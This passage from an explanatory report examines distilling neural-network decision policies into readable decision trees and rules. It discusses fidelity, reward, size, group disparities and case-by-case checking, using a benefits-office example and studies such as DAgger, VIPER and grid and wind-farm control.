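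Schauer also sees rules as a way of allocating power. If a caseworker may set the savings limit aside whenever it seems unfair, the caseworker decides who gets the money and the council's limit is only advice. The people who write a rule decide that certain facts should be ignored, including some that matter, because they don't trust others to weigh them. This conflicts with the principle of total evidence, but the proof that extra facts never hurt assumes that the decision-maker weighs them perfectly. A tired official who warms to articulate applicants might make more mistakes with the extra facts than without them.

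### What a complete rule adds

Supporters of distilled rules can reply that much of this argument isn't aimed at them. It concerns explanations of single decisions, and Freiesleben and colleagues expressly set aside disputes about the decision maker's norms, which they agree are also legitimate grounds for a challenge. A complete rule covers everyone, including people whose files look nothing like Marta's. Dignum and colleagues list kinds of argument that a person might bring against a decision, among them appeals to values, comparisons with similar cases, factual errors and misclassified facts. If the tree has replaced the network, it helps with most of these:

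| Marta's objection | What the complete rule contributes | What she still needs |
|---|---|---|
| The limit of 2,000 euros is too low | Shows the limit and whom it affects | Someone with the power to change it |
| My neighbour is in the same position and got a grant | Shows which differences between them count | The neighbour's figures |
| My savings were only 1,500 euros | Shows that this entry decided the case | A bank statement |
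| You counted my son's account as mine | Shows that the total matters | The office's calculation |
| I can't get at my savings | Shows that the rule ignores this | Someone who may make an exception |
| I really would have lost my home | Nothing | Evidence about her own prospects |

The reply succeeds for the first two objections, on which the three kinds of evidence have little bearing. Even if a hundred networks all gave Marta nothing, she could still argue that the limit is too harsh. For the next two, the rule and the other evidence work together. If the tree only describes a network that still makes the decisions, the middle column becomes guesswork, and Marta might accuse the office of inconsistency over a difference that the network treats quite differently from the tree.

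The reply does not answer the last objection, because the proof about neighbouring errors also applies to complete rules. An applicant at 0.2 who could read the whole artificial credit model would see that it absurdly approves people at 0.3 and refuses people at 0.9, but would still have no claim to a loan. An applicant at 0.9 would have a stronger case, because they could tell the lender that either the approvals at 0.3 or their own refusal must be wrong. That should at least be enough for a review.

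Freiesleben and colleagues also illustrate this point with real records. They trained a three-level decision tree on the German credit data. It refused one applicant because of the state of a current account and a loan term of more than 31 months. According to the records, this applicant was a good risk. Anyone could have followed the tree's path to the refusal, but they could not have found the mistake from it.

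Equally good models can still disagree after the network is replaced. The models Singh and Castillo compared were readable, and an equally accurate tree might set the savings limit at 3,000 euros and pay Marta. With a published tree, though, the council can see that it has a choice and make it openly, for example by taking the most generous of the equally accurate trees.

Once the council has adopted a tree, the office may be tempted to define a correct decision as whatever the tree produces. Its aim would then be to follow its own rule instead of to keep people in their homes, and Marta could no longer object that the rule got her case wrong. To keep that objection open, the office could let a caseworker grant exceptions for facts the tree doesn't cover, and publish each exception with its reasons. If several applicants have locked accounts, the council can change line 2 to count only savings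 that the applicant can withdraw.

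## How much is lost when a policy is distilled

A tree distilled from the office's network will differ from it in some cases. Bewley's argument implies that this loss should be measured in reward for a replacement rule and in fidelity for a surrogate rule. Both kinds of rule must also be short enough to read. Researchers have measured reward, fidelity and size many times, mostly on machines and games, and improving one often worsens another.

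### Why small errors grow

So far, the office has decided each application once, and its decisions have not affected who applies next. A tree that disagrees with the network about 6% of this year's applicants will probably disagree about a similar share next year.

Suppose instead that the office decides every month whether to support each household. The network usually pays a family as soon as it falls a month behind with the rent, so its records include very few families who are six months behind. If a tree that copies the network wrongly refuses a family in January, it will receive the same family's file in February with more arrears, and in March with an eviction notice. The tree's training data included hardly any files like that, so its decisions about them are close to guesswork, and the first mistake makes a second more likely.

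Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a limit on how bad this can get. Let *T* be the number of decisions in a row and ε the copy's error rate in the situations that the teacher gets into. If a bad round costs at most 1, a copy trained in the ordinary way satisfies

extra cost ≤ *T*² × ε

Koster and colleagues' shared-pool game lasts 40 rounds. With an error rate of 1%, the limit is 40² × 0.01 = 16, compared with a worst possible total of 40.

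Counting mistakes makes the square easier to understand. An error rate of 1% over 40 rounds means 0.4 mistakes per game on average. If each mistake spoils only its own round, the extra cost is 0.4. But if all the mistakes fall in the first round, 40% of games start with one, and if each mistake spoils all 40 rounds, the extra cost is 0.4 × 40 = 16. Ross and colleagues point out that the cost does grow with the square of *T* in some problems.

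They also cite a less extreme example, in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. It gets 1% of items wrong when it is given the correct previous item. When it uses its own previous answers instead, their formula gives about 6.4 mistakes in 40 items.

### Training the copy on its own mistakes

The remedy that Ross and colleagues propose is called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

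1. Run the teacher, record the situations it gets into and its decision in each, and train a first copy on these records.
2. Let the copy make the decisions, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Look up what the teacher would have done in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the records, train a new copy on all of them, and return to step 2.
5. After a fixed number of repetitions, keep the copy that does best in a separate test.

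The limit then becomes

extra cost ≤ *u* × *T* × ε + a constant

Here ε is the error rate in the situations the copies themselves get into, and *u* is the most one wrong decision can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over right afterwards. If *u* is 1, the first term is 40 × 0.01 = 0.4 instead of 16. If one mistake can ruin everything that follows, *u* can be as large as *T*, which would make the first term 16 again. *u* is small for a missed payment that the office can make up next month and large for an eviction.

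One experiment used a racing game in which a kart can fall off the track. A person drove some laps, and a program learned to steer from them. Extra laps didn't help, because they were too similar and never included a recovery from a mistake. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of one lap each. In Super Mario Bros., the expert always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so a copy trained only on the expert's play got stuck whenever it stood right next to one.

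Step 2 would be harder for an office than for a game designer. Without a good simulation of its applicants, the office would have to let a half-trained tree decide real cases to find out where the tree goes wrong.

All this applies to rules that replace the network. If the network stays in charge, its decisions determine which files arrive, so a surrogate rule can't lead anyone into an unfamiliar situation. DAgger may even make a surrogate worse. Li, Yu and colleagues (2021) warn in *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion* that the teacher might never encounter some of the situations DAgger adds, but these still shape the tree. A small tree then has fewer questions left for the cases that do occur.

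### Weighting the decisions that matter

DAgger treats all disagreements alike, although some do far more harm than others. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, changed this with a method called VIPER, which later work still uses as a point of comparison. It draws on the teacher's estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the total reward that will follow if someone takes action *a* in situation *s* and the teacher decides everything afterwards. Each situation gets a weight:

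weight(*s*) = *Q*(*s*, teacher's action) − *Q*(*s*, worst action)

In an invented example, the teacher estimates the value of paying one family at 0.8 and of refusing it at 0.2, so the weight is 0.6. Another family will probably manage either way, with values of 0.95 and 0.93 and a weight of 0.02. VIPER is 30 times as likely to pick the first family's file for training. The full procedure is:

1. Run the teacher the first time and the latest tree every time after that. Record the situations and the teacher's action in each.
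2. Add these records to all the earlier ones.
3. Draw a training set from the collection, picking situations in proportion to their weights.
4. Grow a decision tree on that set with CART.
5. Repeat, and return the tree that does best in a test.

DAgger's mathematical guarantee doesn't carry over to decision trees, as Bastani and colleagues acknowledge, so the evidence for VIPER is experimental. Their main test was the video game Pong, with the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle as inputs. A VIPER tree with 769 nodes (questions and leaves together) matched the network's perfect score of 21, while trees grown with plain DAgger needed 7,967 nodes to do the same. VIPER needed only 127 nodes, about a sixth as many, to score 20. Balancing a pole on a moving cart took a tree with a single question and two possible answers. Controlling a simulated running robot called half-cheetah took 9,757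 nodes, and the tree's reward was 4,014, compared with the network's 4,189.

Bastani and colleagues wanted trees that software could check, whether or not people could read them. In a simplified version of Pong, a 31-node tree played perfectly in trial games. The checking software then found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle wavered and could miss the ball. The network didn't fail from that position, so distillation had introduced the fault. The researchers added one question at the top of the tree, and the software proved in under five seconds that the new tree never loses. An office's tree could have a similar fault that affects a few households and doesn't show up in its average results, but someone can at least find and repair a fault in a tree without retraining.

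The weights also affect whose cases the tree gets right. A household has a low weight if the network predicts that a grant would make little difference to it, so the tree is more likely to depart from the network's decision there. That is reasonable if the network's estimates are good, but if they are biased against some group, the tree will follow the network least closely for the people whose needs the network underestimates.

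### High reward, low fidelity

A copy that nearly always agrees with its teacher can still earn none of the teacher's reward. Bastani and colleagues prove this with an artificial task that amounts to walking along a corridor. In a version with a limit of 30 steps, there is a prize of 30 behind a door near the left end and a prize of 29.5 at the right end. The teacher starts in the middle, walks left and goes through the door. A copy that always walks left agrees with the teacher at every step until the door, then walks past it and gets nothing. Another copy, which always walks right, collects 29.5 even though it disagrees with the teacher at every step but the last.

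A distillation method that optimizes for reward can produce rules that perform well but describe the original policy poorly. *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Chen and Tan, 2023) criticizes VIPER and similar methods for this. On one task in the strategy game StarCraft II, VIPER's rules successfully explained the network only about 40% of the time. The paper's method reduces the reward when the rules' choices differ from the network's.

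Fidelity can mean that a distilled policy chooses the same actions as the original or that it earns a similar total reward. Dahlin, Kalagarla and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, distilled a network that gets an underpowered car up a hill by rocking it back and forth into decision trees. Trees with at least seven levels did as well as the network or slightly better. Deeper trees agreed with more of the network's individual actions, but the total reward they achieved from 400 starting points was slightly less similar to the network's.

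The clearest recent example comes from electricity. Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, trained a network to prevent overloads on a simulated grid with 14 substations by changing how equipment is connected. It had 219 actions to choose from. They recorded its choices whenever a power line was above 85% of its capacity, then fitted a decision tree with 100 leaves and 18 levels, as well as a random forest of 100 much larger trees. Each controller then ran the grid for 100 simulated periods of up to three weeks:

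| Controller | Agreement with the network's first choice | Average reward | Periods completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action | | 1,821 | 3 |
| Network | | 4,530 | 37 |
| Tree | 78.3% | 5,584 | 59 |
| Forest | 63.3% | 5,581 | 59 |

The tree's reward was 23% higher than the network's, although the tree's choice differed from the network's first choice in more than a fifth of the test situations. The tree picked one of the network's top three choices in 99.9% of the situations. The forest matched the network even less often and did just as well as the tree.

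Dmitruka and Freivalds offer several reasons why the tree outperformed the network. The network had not finished learning and still chose partly at random, while the tree always makes the same choice in the same situation. The tree also learned only from situations in which the grid was under stress, so its rules didn't have to cover quiet periods. These reasons suggest that the tree beat a mediocre network, and a better-trained one might have outperformed the tree. The tree also wasn't safer in every respect, since it briefly pushed a line above 120% of its limit in one of the periods it completed.

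The tree would also be misleading as a description of the network, because the network's choices depended mostly on how heavily loaded the lines were, while the tree's depended mostly on which equipment was connected where. The researchers measured this by scrambling one input at a time, a method that can mislead when inputs are related. But if they are right, an engineer who used the tree to find out why the network had acted would get a reason that had little to do with the network's choice. A surrogate rule that usually gives the right decision could mislead an applicant in the same way.

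A rule can have high fidelity and still explain little if the policy usually takes the same action. One leaf of the grid tree covers 89.6% of the samples and always prescribes the same action. If the office's network refused nine applicants in ten, the rule "refuse everyone" would have a fidelity of 0.90 and explain nothing. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) reports an extreme case among networks that play video games. One network for the maze game Ms. Pac-Man always took the same action, so a one-line rule would copy it perfectly. Fidelity figures are more informative alongside the score of the best constant answer.

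### The price of readability at a wind farm

A wind farm usually sells its electricity a day ahead, based on a forecast. If it produces more or less than it sold, it pays or earns a price for the difference that depends on whether the grid has a surplus or a shortage. Nobody knows the price for a given quarter-hour until it is over. In *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control*, Bruninx, Verstraeten and colleagues (2026) trained a network to decide every minute how far an offshore farm in Belgium should depart from its day-ahead schedule, and distilled the network into several readable policies.

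The main copy is an additive model, the type that Tan and colleagues used to audit COMPAS. It adds up contributions from single inputs and pairs of inputs, and people can view each contribution as a curve or a coloured chart. The researchers trained on 18 months of real data and simulated the following six months. Because the decisions are amounts, they measured agreement using R², which is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for a copy that always gives the average. Costs are in euros per megawatt of capacity per quarter-hour.

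| Controller | R² | Cost | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | | 3.22 | |
| Price limits, common in the industry | | 1.47 | 54% |
| Tree with two levels | 0.38 | 1.21 | 62% |
| Tree with three levels | 0.45 | 0.75 | 77% |
| Additive model, all terms | 0.61 | 0.36 | 89% |
| Additive model, experts' terms | 0.57 | 0.63 | 80% |
| The same, weighted by value | 0.57 | 0.58 | 82% |
| Network | | 0.21 | 93% |

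The final, readable policy cut costs by 82%, and the network cut them by 93%. For a 370-megawatt farm like this one, the difference is about 13,000 euros a day. But the readable policy saves more than twice that amount compared with the price limits that operators commonly use now. An office that already decides by a simple rule could likewise compare a distilled rule with its current rule as well as with the network.

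Most of the loss came from making the policy justifiable, not from making it readable. Replacing the network with the full additive model made the policy readable and raised the cost by 0.15. The cost rose by another 0.27 when the researchers kept only terms that an expert could defend to the grid operator. For instance, the full model tended to raise output if the farm had already overproduced in that quarter of an hour, even when the excess came from a bad forecast and the grid didn't need the power. The researchers replaced that term with one that responds only when the farm is deliberately holding back output.

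Weighting the training data by value, much as VIPER does, brought the cost back down by almost 8%. R² stayed at 0.57, so the policy improved without matching the network any more closely.

One of the policy's curves also looked odd. It showed the farm cutting output especially sharply when the latest price estimate lay between −150 and −200 euros, more sharply than at lower prices. The network did the same. Bruninx and colleagues found that the final price was more likely to end up negative in that range, possibly because other companies' controllers hadn't reacted yet. An unexplained limit in an office's tree would deserve the same kind of investigation, which might or might not show that the limit is sensible.

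### Trees too large to read

The wind farm's rules fitted the network loosely, but close copies tend to be very large. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) distilled networks that steer a team of simulated drones, which exchange messages and try to catch three targets without colliding. With five drones, fidelity was 91.2% for trees of 10 levels and 97.9% for trees of 15 levels, which had about 1,800 leaves per drone. Trees of 20 levels raised fidelity only to 98.3% but had about 4,200 leaves per drone.

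The choice of inputs affected fidelity more than the last few thousand leaves did. When trees with 15 levels could use only the drones' raw readings, their fidelity was 78.2%. Adding facts that the researchers computed in advance, such as the distance to the nearest target, raised it by 19.7 points. An office might likewise improve a small tree more by adding an input such as "months of rent that savings would cover" than by allowing hundreds of extra leaves.

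The bound that Farooq and Iqbal derive is too loose to show how much the remaining 2.1% disagreement between the trees and the original networks could matter. It adds 200 steps × 0.021 = 4.2 to the probability of an accident, which cannot exceed 1. So they ran the networks 10,000 times. Collisions occurred in 0.2% of runs, compared with the 0.3% predicted from the trees. The gap was wider for catching all three targets, which happened in 48.2% of runs, compared with a predicted 43.8%. The disagreements occurred mostly where several drones were close enough to exchange messages, and rarely where two were about to collide.

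Every decision in a tree with 1,800 leaves follows from written conditions, but the tree is too long for an applicant to read. Printed at 50 leaves to a page, it would fill 36 pages. Farooq and Iqbal treat the full trees as material for automated checking and suggest that human auditors read extracts of 8 to 15 nodes.

Marta could still follow her own path of at most 15 questions through a tree like that and check the entries it used. But savings might come up in a hundred other places, each with a different limit, so she couldn't tell whether hers was unusually strict, and the council couldn't sensibly debate the rule as a whole. A huge tree therefore helps people correct a wrong savings figure but hardly helps them challenge a bad policy.

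One way to get a smaller tree is to prune a large one. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* starts from trees with at most 1,024 leaves and counts how often each node is used. The program removes the least-used nodes, runs the smaller tree and keeps the change only if the reward hasn't fallen too far. On most tasks, the reward declines slowly at first and then drops steeply. But a smaller tree doesn't always earn less. On one version of a spacecraft-landing task, the full tree achieved 89.8% of the network's reward, a tree with 126 leaves 62.1%, and one with 32 leaves 78.4%. Results varied so much between runs that the order of the last two may be chance. On another version, the unpruned tree earned a reward of 233, compared with 149 for its network.

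Some tasks seem to need a large tree. On half-cheetah, the tree of at most 1,024 leaves scored 5,023, or 56% of the network's 8,898. VIPER's tree kept 96% of its teacher's reward on that task, but it had several times as many leaves and its teacher was much weaker. Pruning rarely used branches is also risky for an office, because one of those branches may cover households with a disabled child, and a check on total reward would barely show its removal.

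Another way to save space is to allow more complicated questions. Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues (2026), in *ORCAID*, use conditions on weighted sums instead of single facts. In the grants example, such a condition could be

income + 0.5 × savings − 300 × months overdue > 2,000

Marta's total is 1,450 + 1,300 − 900 = 1,850, so she falls below the limit. One line like this can replace many ordinary questions. On the hill-climbing car task, two rules performed as well as the network. Across nine control tasks, the method's rules did at least as well as ordinary decision trees. They were also much smaller on every task except half-cheetah, where the ordinary trees earned far less reward. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues also found that the rules closest to the network's actions didn't always earn the most reward, because small deviations add up over time.

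Marta can check the sum with a calculator, but the sum no longer has a separate savings limit that she could challenge as too low. She would have to argue about whether a month's arrears should count for 300 euros. It is unclear whether people find a few such sums easier than a longer list of simple questions. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues had six language models judge readability and left a survey of people for later, and the pruning study counted leaves rather than testing people.

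### Little evidence from lending, welfare or health

Nearly all of this evidence comes from engineering and games. None of the studies in this section distilled a policy for lending money, paying benefits or treating patients. The closest are Craven and Shavlik's heart-disease tree and Sabbatini and Calegari's loan rules, which concern single decisions on stored records. Koster and colleagues tested a written rule on people making repeated decisions, but in a game.

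The engineering results may be too pessimistic for an office that decides each application once, because its errors don't compound in the same way. They are probably too optimistic in another respect, because engineers can judge a tree by its overall performance. A grid operator has no reason to mind which fifth of the situations the tree handled differently, as long as the power stays on, but a household that loses its grant because the tree departed from the original policy isn't helped by better decisions elsewhere.

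An office that decides every month could adapt DAgger. Whenever a file looked unlike anything in the training data, such as a family with six months of arrears, a caseworker would decide instead of the tree. The office would add those decisions to its records and train a new tree from time to time. The caseworker would have the same role as the human driver in the kart experiment, and decisions about families harmed by the tree's mistakes would no longer be guesses.

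## Whether a rule that is right on average is true for one person

Suppose the office keeps its network and publishes, in good faith, a decision tree that describes it. In one year, the network refuses 1,000 of 10,000 applications, and the tree has a fidelity of 95%. The tree and the network therefore disagree about 500 applications, and the fidelity figure doesn't show whose they are.

### Fidelity among the refused

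| Where the 500 disagreements fall | Fidelity among the refused | Fidelity among the approved | Refused applicants whom the tree would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| All among the refused | 50% | 100% | 500 |
| Evenly spread | 95% | 95% | 50 |
| All among the approved | 100% | 94.4% | 0 |

In the first row, half of the refused applicants receive a rule under which the office should have paid them. Few of the 9,000 people who got a grant will read the rule, so the 95% mostly measures how well the tree describes decisions that nobody wants to dispute.

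The worst case depends on how rare refusals are:

fidelity among the refused ≥ 1 − (1 − overall fidelity) ÷ share refused

If a rule's overall fidelity is 95% and the AI policy refuses 10% of people, the rule's fidelity among those refused could be as low as 1 − 0.05 ÷ 0.10 = 0.5, or 50%. With an overall fidelity of 90%, it could be zero, as it is for the rule "pay everyone", which gets every refusal wrong. To guarantee 95% fidelity among the refused, the office would need 99.5% overall.

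Errors also tend to concentrate among refused applicants, because each leaf of the tree gives the decision that most of its training cases received. If a leaf contains 60 households that the network paid and 40 that it refused, the tree pays all 100 and so departs from the network's decision for the 40 refused. When nine applicants in ten get a grant, most mixed leaves will contain more paid households than refused ones. The office can reduce these errors by counting each refusal several times when it grows the tree, but this produces more errors among approved applicants.

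Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, scores a rule by how much it improves on a constant answer such as "pay everyone":

skill = 1 − (disagreement of the rule ÷ disagreement of the constant answer)

Burger works with probabilities, but the formula also works for yes-or-no decisions. "Pay everyone" disagrees with the network 1,000 times and the tree disagrees with the network 500 times, so the tree's skill is 0.5, which is less reassuring than 95%.

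A rule fitted to cases similar to one person's, as LORE and LIME provide, has the same problem on a smaller scale. Burger picked 50 points where a network's prediction was almost evenly split, fitted a simple model around each, and tested it on 4,500 invented cases nearby. Only 4.3% of those cases were very close to the point, so errors there hardly affected the average. The average squared difference between the two models' probabilities was 0.054 across all the nearby cases and 0.109 among the closest ones. At the points themselves, the simple model's probability was off by about 19 percentage points. Burger chose difficult points deliberately, but borderline applicants probably also have the most to gain from a challenge.

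### Fidelity for different groups

An honest rule can describe one group's decisions better than another's, even if nobody chose it to mislead. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, measured this on four sets of records. They trained a neural network on each, fitted several kinds of explanation to it, and calculated how far fidelity for the worst-served group fell below the average:

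| What the network predicts | Groups compared | Shortfall with a decision tree | Shortfall with LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | Men and women | 1.1 points | 6.9 points |
| Passing the bar exam | Five racial groups | 11.5 points | 21.4 points |
| Death in intensive care | Men and women | 1.1 points | 0.8 points |
| Reoffending | Two racial groups | 0.9 points | 0.9 points |

Three of the four trees worked almost equally well for every group, so a large gap isn't inevitable. But nobody could have picked out the bar exam tree by its average. The worst-served group also wasn't always the smallest, so it's hard to guess which group to check.

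In *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (2024), Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues looked for the causes by simulating 20,000 people and explaining the resulting models with LIME. The gap was at most 1.6 points when one group had few training records or when a relevant fact was left out of the network. It reached 4.5 points when the training records covered only part of a group's range. The largest gap, 27.6 points, appeared when the same fact meant different things in different groups. At the grants office, savings could be such a fact, since self-employed applicants may owe part of theirs in tax. A network can pick up this difference from other entries in the file, but a short rule with one savings limit can't express it.

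In these simulations, when group membership actually mattered, gaps were smaller if the network had it as an input. An office that removes a sensitive fact to make its network fairer may therefore make the explanations less equal. On real income data, Mhasawade and colleagues found gaps of 7 to 8 points between men and women for neural networks.

Attempts to close the gaps have had mixed results. Balagopalan and colleagues grew new trees on data with equal numbers from each group, but this didn't reliably help and in one case made things considerably worse. Training a fairer network cut the average gap between racial groups on the bar exam data from 7.4 points to 0.8. However, to get close to equal pass rates, a network had to predict that over 99% of students would pass, which almost any rule can copy.

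Explanations can also be worse for some people in ways other than fidelity. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) examines models that read text, using pairs of sentences that differ only in words such as "she" and "he". Besides faithfulness, it considers whether one group gets explanations that are more complicated or that change more when the text is slightly altered. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, add that all groups should be equally able to understand an explanation and act on it, which no measurement of the model alone can establish.

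### New applicants and new networks

The office tests its tree on the people who have applied so far. If different people apply next year, the tree's fidelity can fall even if the network doesn't change. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a network on California housing data from only the middle 80% of incomes, then fitted a simple weighted sum to its predictions. The match, measured by R², was about 0.65 for those incomes and for the richest tenth, but only 0.29 for the poorest tenth. A recession could lower the tree's fidelity in the same way if households poorer than any in the office's records began applying for grants.

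One precaution is to choose a rule that would still fit if the population changed. In *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations*, Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani (2020) consider a range of small shifts in people's data and pick the rule whose worst result over that range is best. In tests on health, criminal justice and education data, their rules fitted the original population at least as well as LIME and SHAP did, and held up better on a different population, such as patients from another county. The method protects only against shifts of the kind and size included in that range.

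The network may change too. Liu and colleagues point out that methods for extracting rules assume a fixed network and a fixed task, although organisations may go on training a network while they use it. Suppose the office retrains its network in June, and the new version decides 8% of cases differently from the old one. The tree differed from the old version in 5% of cases. If those cases all lie among the 8%, the tree now matches the new network in them and differs from it in only 3% of cases. If none do, it differs in 13%. Fidelity could be anywhere between 87% and 97%, so the office has to measure it again.

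Someone the network refuses in July needs a description of the July network, so even a stable overall figure would be of little help to them. If the retraining affected mostly borderline households, the overall figure could stay at 95% while the tree became wrong for many of the people likely to complain.

### The right decision for the wrong reason

In the cases so far, the tree misled people because its decision differed from the network's. The tree can also reach the same decision for a different reason, which fidelity doesn't measure.

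If the network refuses households with high incomes, and high incomes and expensive postcodes almost always go together in this city, a tree that uses only postcodes would match the network's decisions nearly perfectly. If a clerk then typed an extra digit into the income of a woman who lives in an expensive district, the network would refuse her because of the false income, but the explanation she gets from the tree would be her postcode. Her postcode is recorded correctly, so she would have no reason to check the income entry.

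Lakkaraju and colleagues reduce the problem to two perfectly correlated facts. The black box uses one and the rule uses the other, so fidelity is 100%, but only as long as the two facts agree. Rudin gives an example involving race. Most models that predict reoffending use age and criminal history but not race. Because the three are correlated, a fairly accurate description of such a model could be that it predicts an arrest because the person is black, even though the model doesn't use race. A rule can also use an acceptable fact that is correlated with a forbidden one used by the network.

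The problem is easy to overlook, even in a careful comparison of explanations. *ReasonX* (2026) presents two decision trees that both correctly predict that the same person earns more than $50,000. Both use capital gains, but the first also uses age and the second uses education. The second tree is a surrogate for a more complex model, with a fidelity of 0.921. The comparison treats education as that model's own reason, but the fidelity figure doesn't support this inference.

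The office can test whether a rule holds for one person by changing the fact that the rule names and running the network again. If Marta's letter gives her savings as the reason for refusal, the office can lower them to 1,900 euros in a copy of her file. If the network then approves, her savings made the difference. A second refusal is harder to interpret, because her savings may have been one of two facts that were each enough for a refusal. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, describes broader versions of this check. One lists the facts that matter most to the network's decision about a person, does the same for the rules, and counts how many facts appear on both lists. Another compares the changes that would reverse each decision.

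These tests are harder when facts are correlated. To separate the effect of income from that of postcode, the tester has to invent people with a low income and an expensive address. Few such people appear in the network's training data, so it may treat them erratically. Burger changed two almost perfectly correlated measurements independently and found that 66% of the resulting records were unusual compared with the real data, against 12% when the changes preserved the correlation. Preserving the correlation keeps the records realistic but makes it hard to tell which of the two facts the model uses.

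Other choices in the procedure also matter. In another experiment, Burger explained a random forest's predictions for 250 people with LIME's fitting method and varied how the invented cases were drawn. Shuffling some or all of the columns changed the top-ranked reason in 16% to 20% of cases, while agreement with the forest barely changed. Drawing a new sample in the same way changed the top-ranked reason in 8%. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that different measures of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, so the choice of measure partly determines which explanation is judged more faithful.

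The method of Lakkaraju and colleagues offers some protection here. Suppose a rule's average error is at most ε even after the worst small change to each person's data. Then changing one fact slightly moves the rule's output and the network's output by amounts that differ by at most 2ε on average, because the two outputs are within ε of each other on average both before and after the change. A rule based on postcodes would fail this condition if the allowed changes included changes to income alone. But this guarantee, too, holds only on average, and it doesn't cover larger changes.

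### What a proof about the tree covers

People can prove things about a tree that they can't easily prove about a network. On the tree at the start of this report, anyone can confirm that a household with an income of at most 1,800 euros, savings of at most 2,000 and two months of unpaid rent always gets a grant. The city council can promise this to every such household if the tree makes the decisions. But the proof doesn't cover decisions made by the network, and the 500 disagreements between the two could include those households.

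In their study of drones, Farooq and Iqbal used software to check 18 properties of their distilled trees, such as a low probability of collision, and 16 held. They say this verifies an abstraction, not the networks themselves. Their simulations of the networks support the safety figures only for drones that start from random positions, as they did in training.

Their theoretical limit was too loose to help over 200 steps, but the version for a single decision is more informative:

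share of cases in which the network breaks a promise ≤ share in which the tree breaks it + (1 − fidelity)

If the promise always holds for the tree, it fails for at most 5% of applicants under the network. That is still up to 500 households, and a household cannot tell from the proof whether it is one of them.

A rule is certain to match the model for each person only if the two agree on every possible input. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes a method by Vidal and Schiffer that converts any random forest into the smallest single decision tree with exactly the same behaviour. Proofs about the tree's behaviour then also hold for the forest, and so do the reasons for a decision, because changing any fact has the same effect on both. But the method works for collections of trees and not for neural networks, the computation can become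 impractically long, and even the smallest exact tree may be too big to read. If the tree is readable, the office no longer needs the original model, as Rudin has objected.

### Checking every decision

The easiest remedy is to publish more figures. The office could report fidelity separately for refusals and approvals, and break each down by every group it can identify. Balagopalan and colleagues recommend analysing groups separately, and doing so takes only some computing. Readers would then know how often the tree misdescribes refusals of people like them, but not whether it misdescribes their own refusal.

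Even that is less certain when the group is small. If the tree matched all 30 refusals in a group this year, the true rate of disagreement for similar applicants could still be about 7%, because a tree with that rate would match 30 in a row about one time in ten.

To check whether the rule holds for an individual, the office can run both the tree and the network on every application and send disagreements to a caseworker before any letter goes out. This guarantees that nobody receives a rule that contradicts their decision. In the example, caseworkers would review 500 files a year, or about two every working day. At half an hour each, that takes 250 hours, compared with 5,000 hours to read all 10,000 applications.

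The office could save time by reviewing only the cases in which the network refuses and the tree would pay, since applicants in the other disagreements already have their grants. That would leave between 0 and 500 files, depending on how the disagreements are distributed, and 50 if they are evenly spread. If fidelity dropped to 87% after the retraining in June, the full caseload would rise to 1,300 a year.

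Running the network and the tree side by side also gives early warning if they start to disagree more often. The office should expect about 42 disagreements a month, and 80 would be far more than chance could plausibly explain. Before it uses a retrained network, the office should also run the new version and the tree on last year's applications, so that the published figures describe the network in use, although only for applicants like last year's. If the figures are poor, the office has to distil a new tree, and it should keep the old one for people whom the old network refused.

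Recent research offers a statistical guarantee for choosing between a simple model and a black box case by case. Uddin, Khider and Bauer (2026), in *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, train a small "gate" that predicts from a person's facts whether the simple model will do well enough. They then use a separate set of cases to choose how high the gate's score must be. The guarantee is that, with 90% confidence, the share of bad cases among those sent to the simple model stays below a chosen limit. With a limit of 20% and a lenient definition of "well enough", the gate sent 66% of cases to a decision tree, and 12% of those were bad. (The 35 datasets behind these figures record machine-learning experiments, not decisions about people.)

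The grants office doesn't need a gate to find disagreements, because it already runs the network on everyone. The statistics behind the gate are more useful for checking reasons, because that takes longer than comparing two decisions. A caseworker could draw 300 refusals at random and test whether the reason in each letter affected the network's decision. If all 300 passed, the office could be 90% confident that fewer than 0.8% of refusal letters give a wrong reason.

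Uddin and colleagues acknowledge that this type of guarantee holds on average but can fail for a subgroup, and that it no longer holds if the pool of applicants changes. They also cite a proof that no method can give an exact guarantee for every kind of person without assumptions about the data. To find out whether the rule is true of Marta, someone has to test it on her file.

### Letting the rule bind

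The office could go further and pay the grant whenever the tree favours the applicant, as suggested in the discussion of fairwashing. It would then refuse only people whom both the network and the tree refuse. If all 500 disagreements are among people the network refused, this adds 500 grants to the 9,000, or 5.6%. If the disagreements are spread evenly across all applicants, it adds 50 grants, or 0.6%.

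If the promise also covers corrected files, it lets people contest decisions through the tree as well as settling disagreements. Suppose Marta proves that her savings were 1,500 euros all along. If she qualifies under the tree with that figure, the office has to pay her, whatever the network's output for the corrected file. It no longer matters whether her savings actually led to the network's original decision. Leonelli objects that someone who challenges an after-the-fact explanation is challenging only an approximation of the system that decided. But when the rule is binding, a successful challenge to the approximation is enough to get the money.

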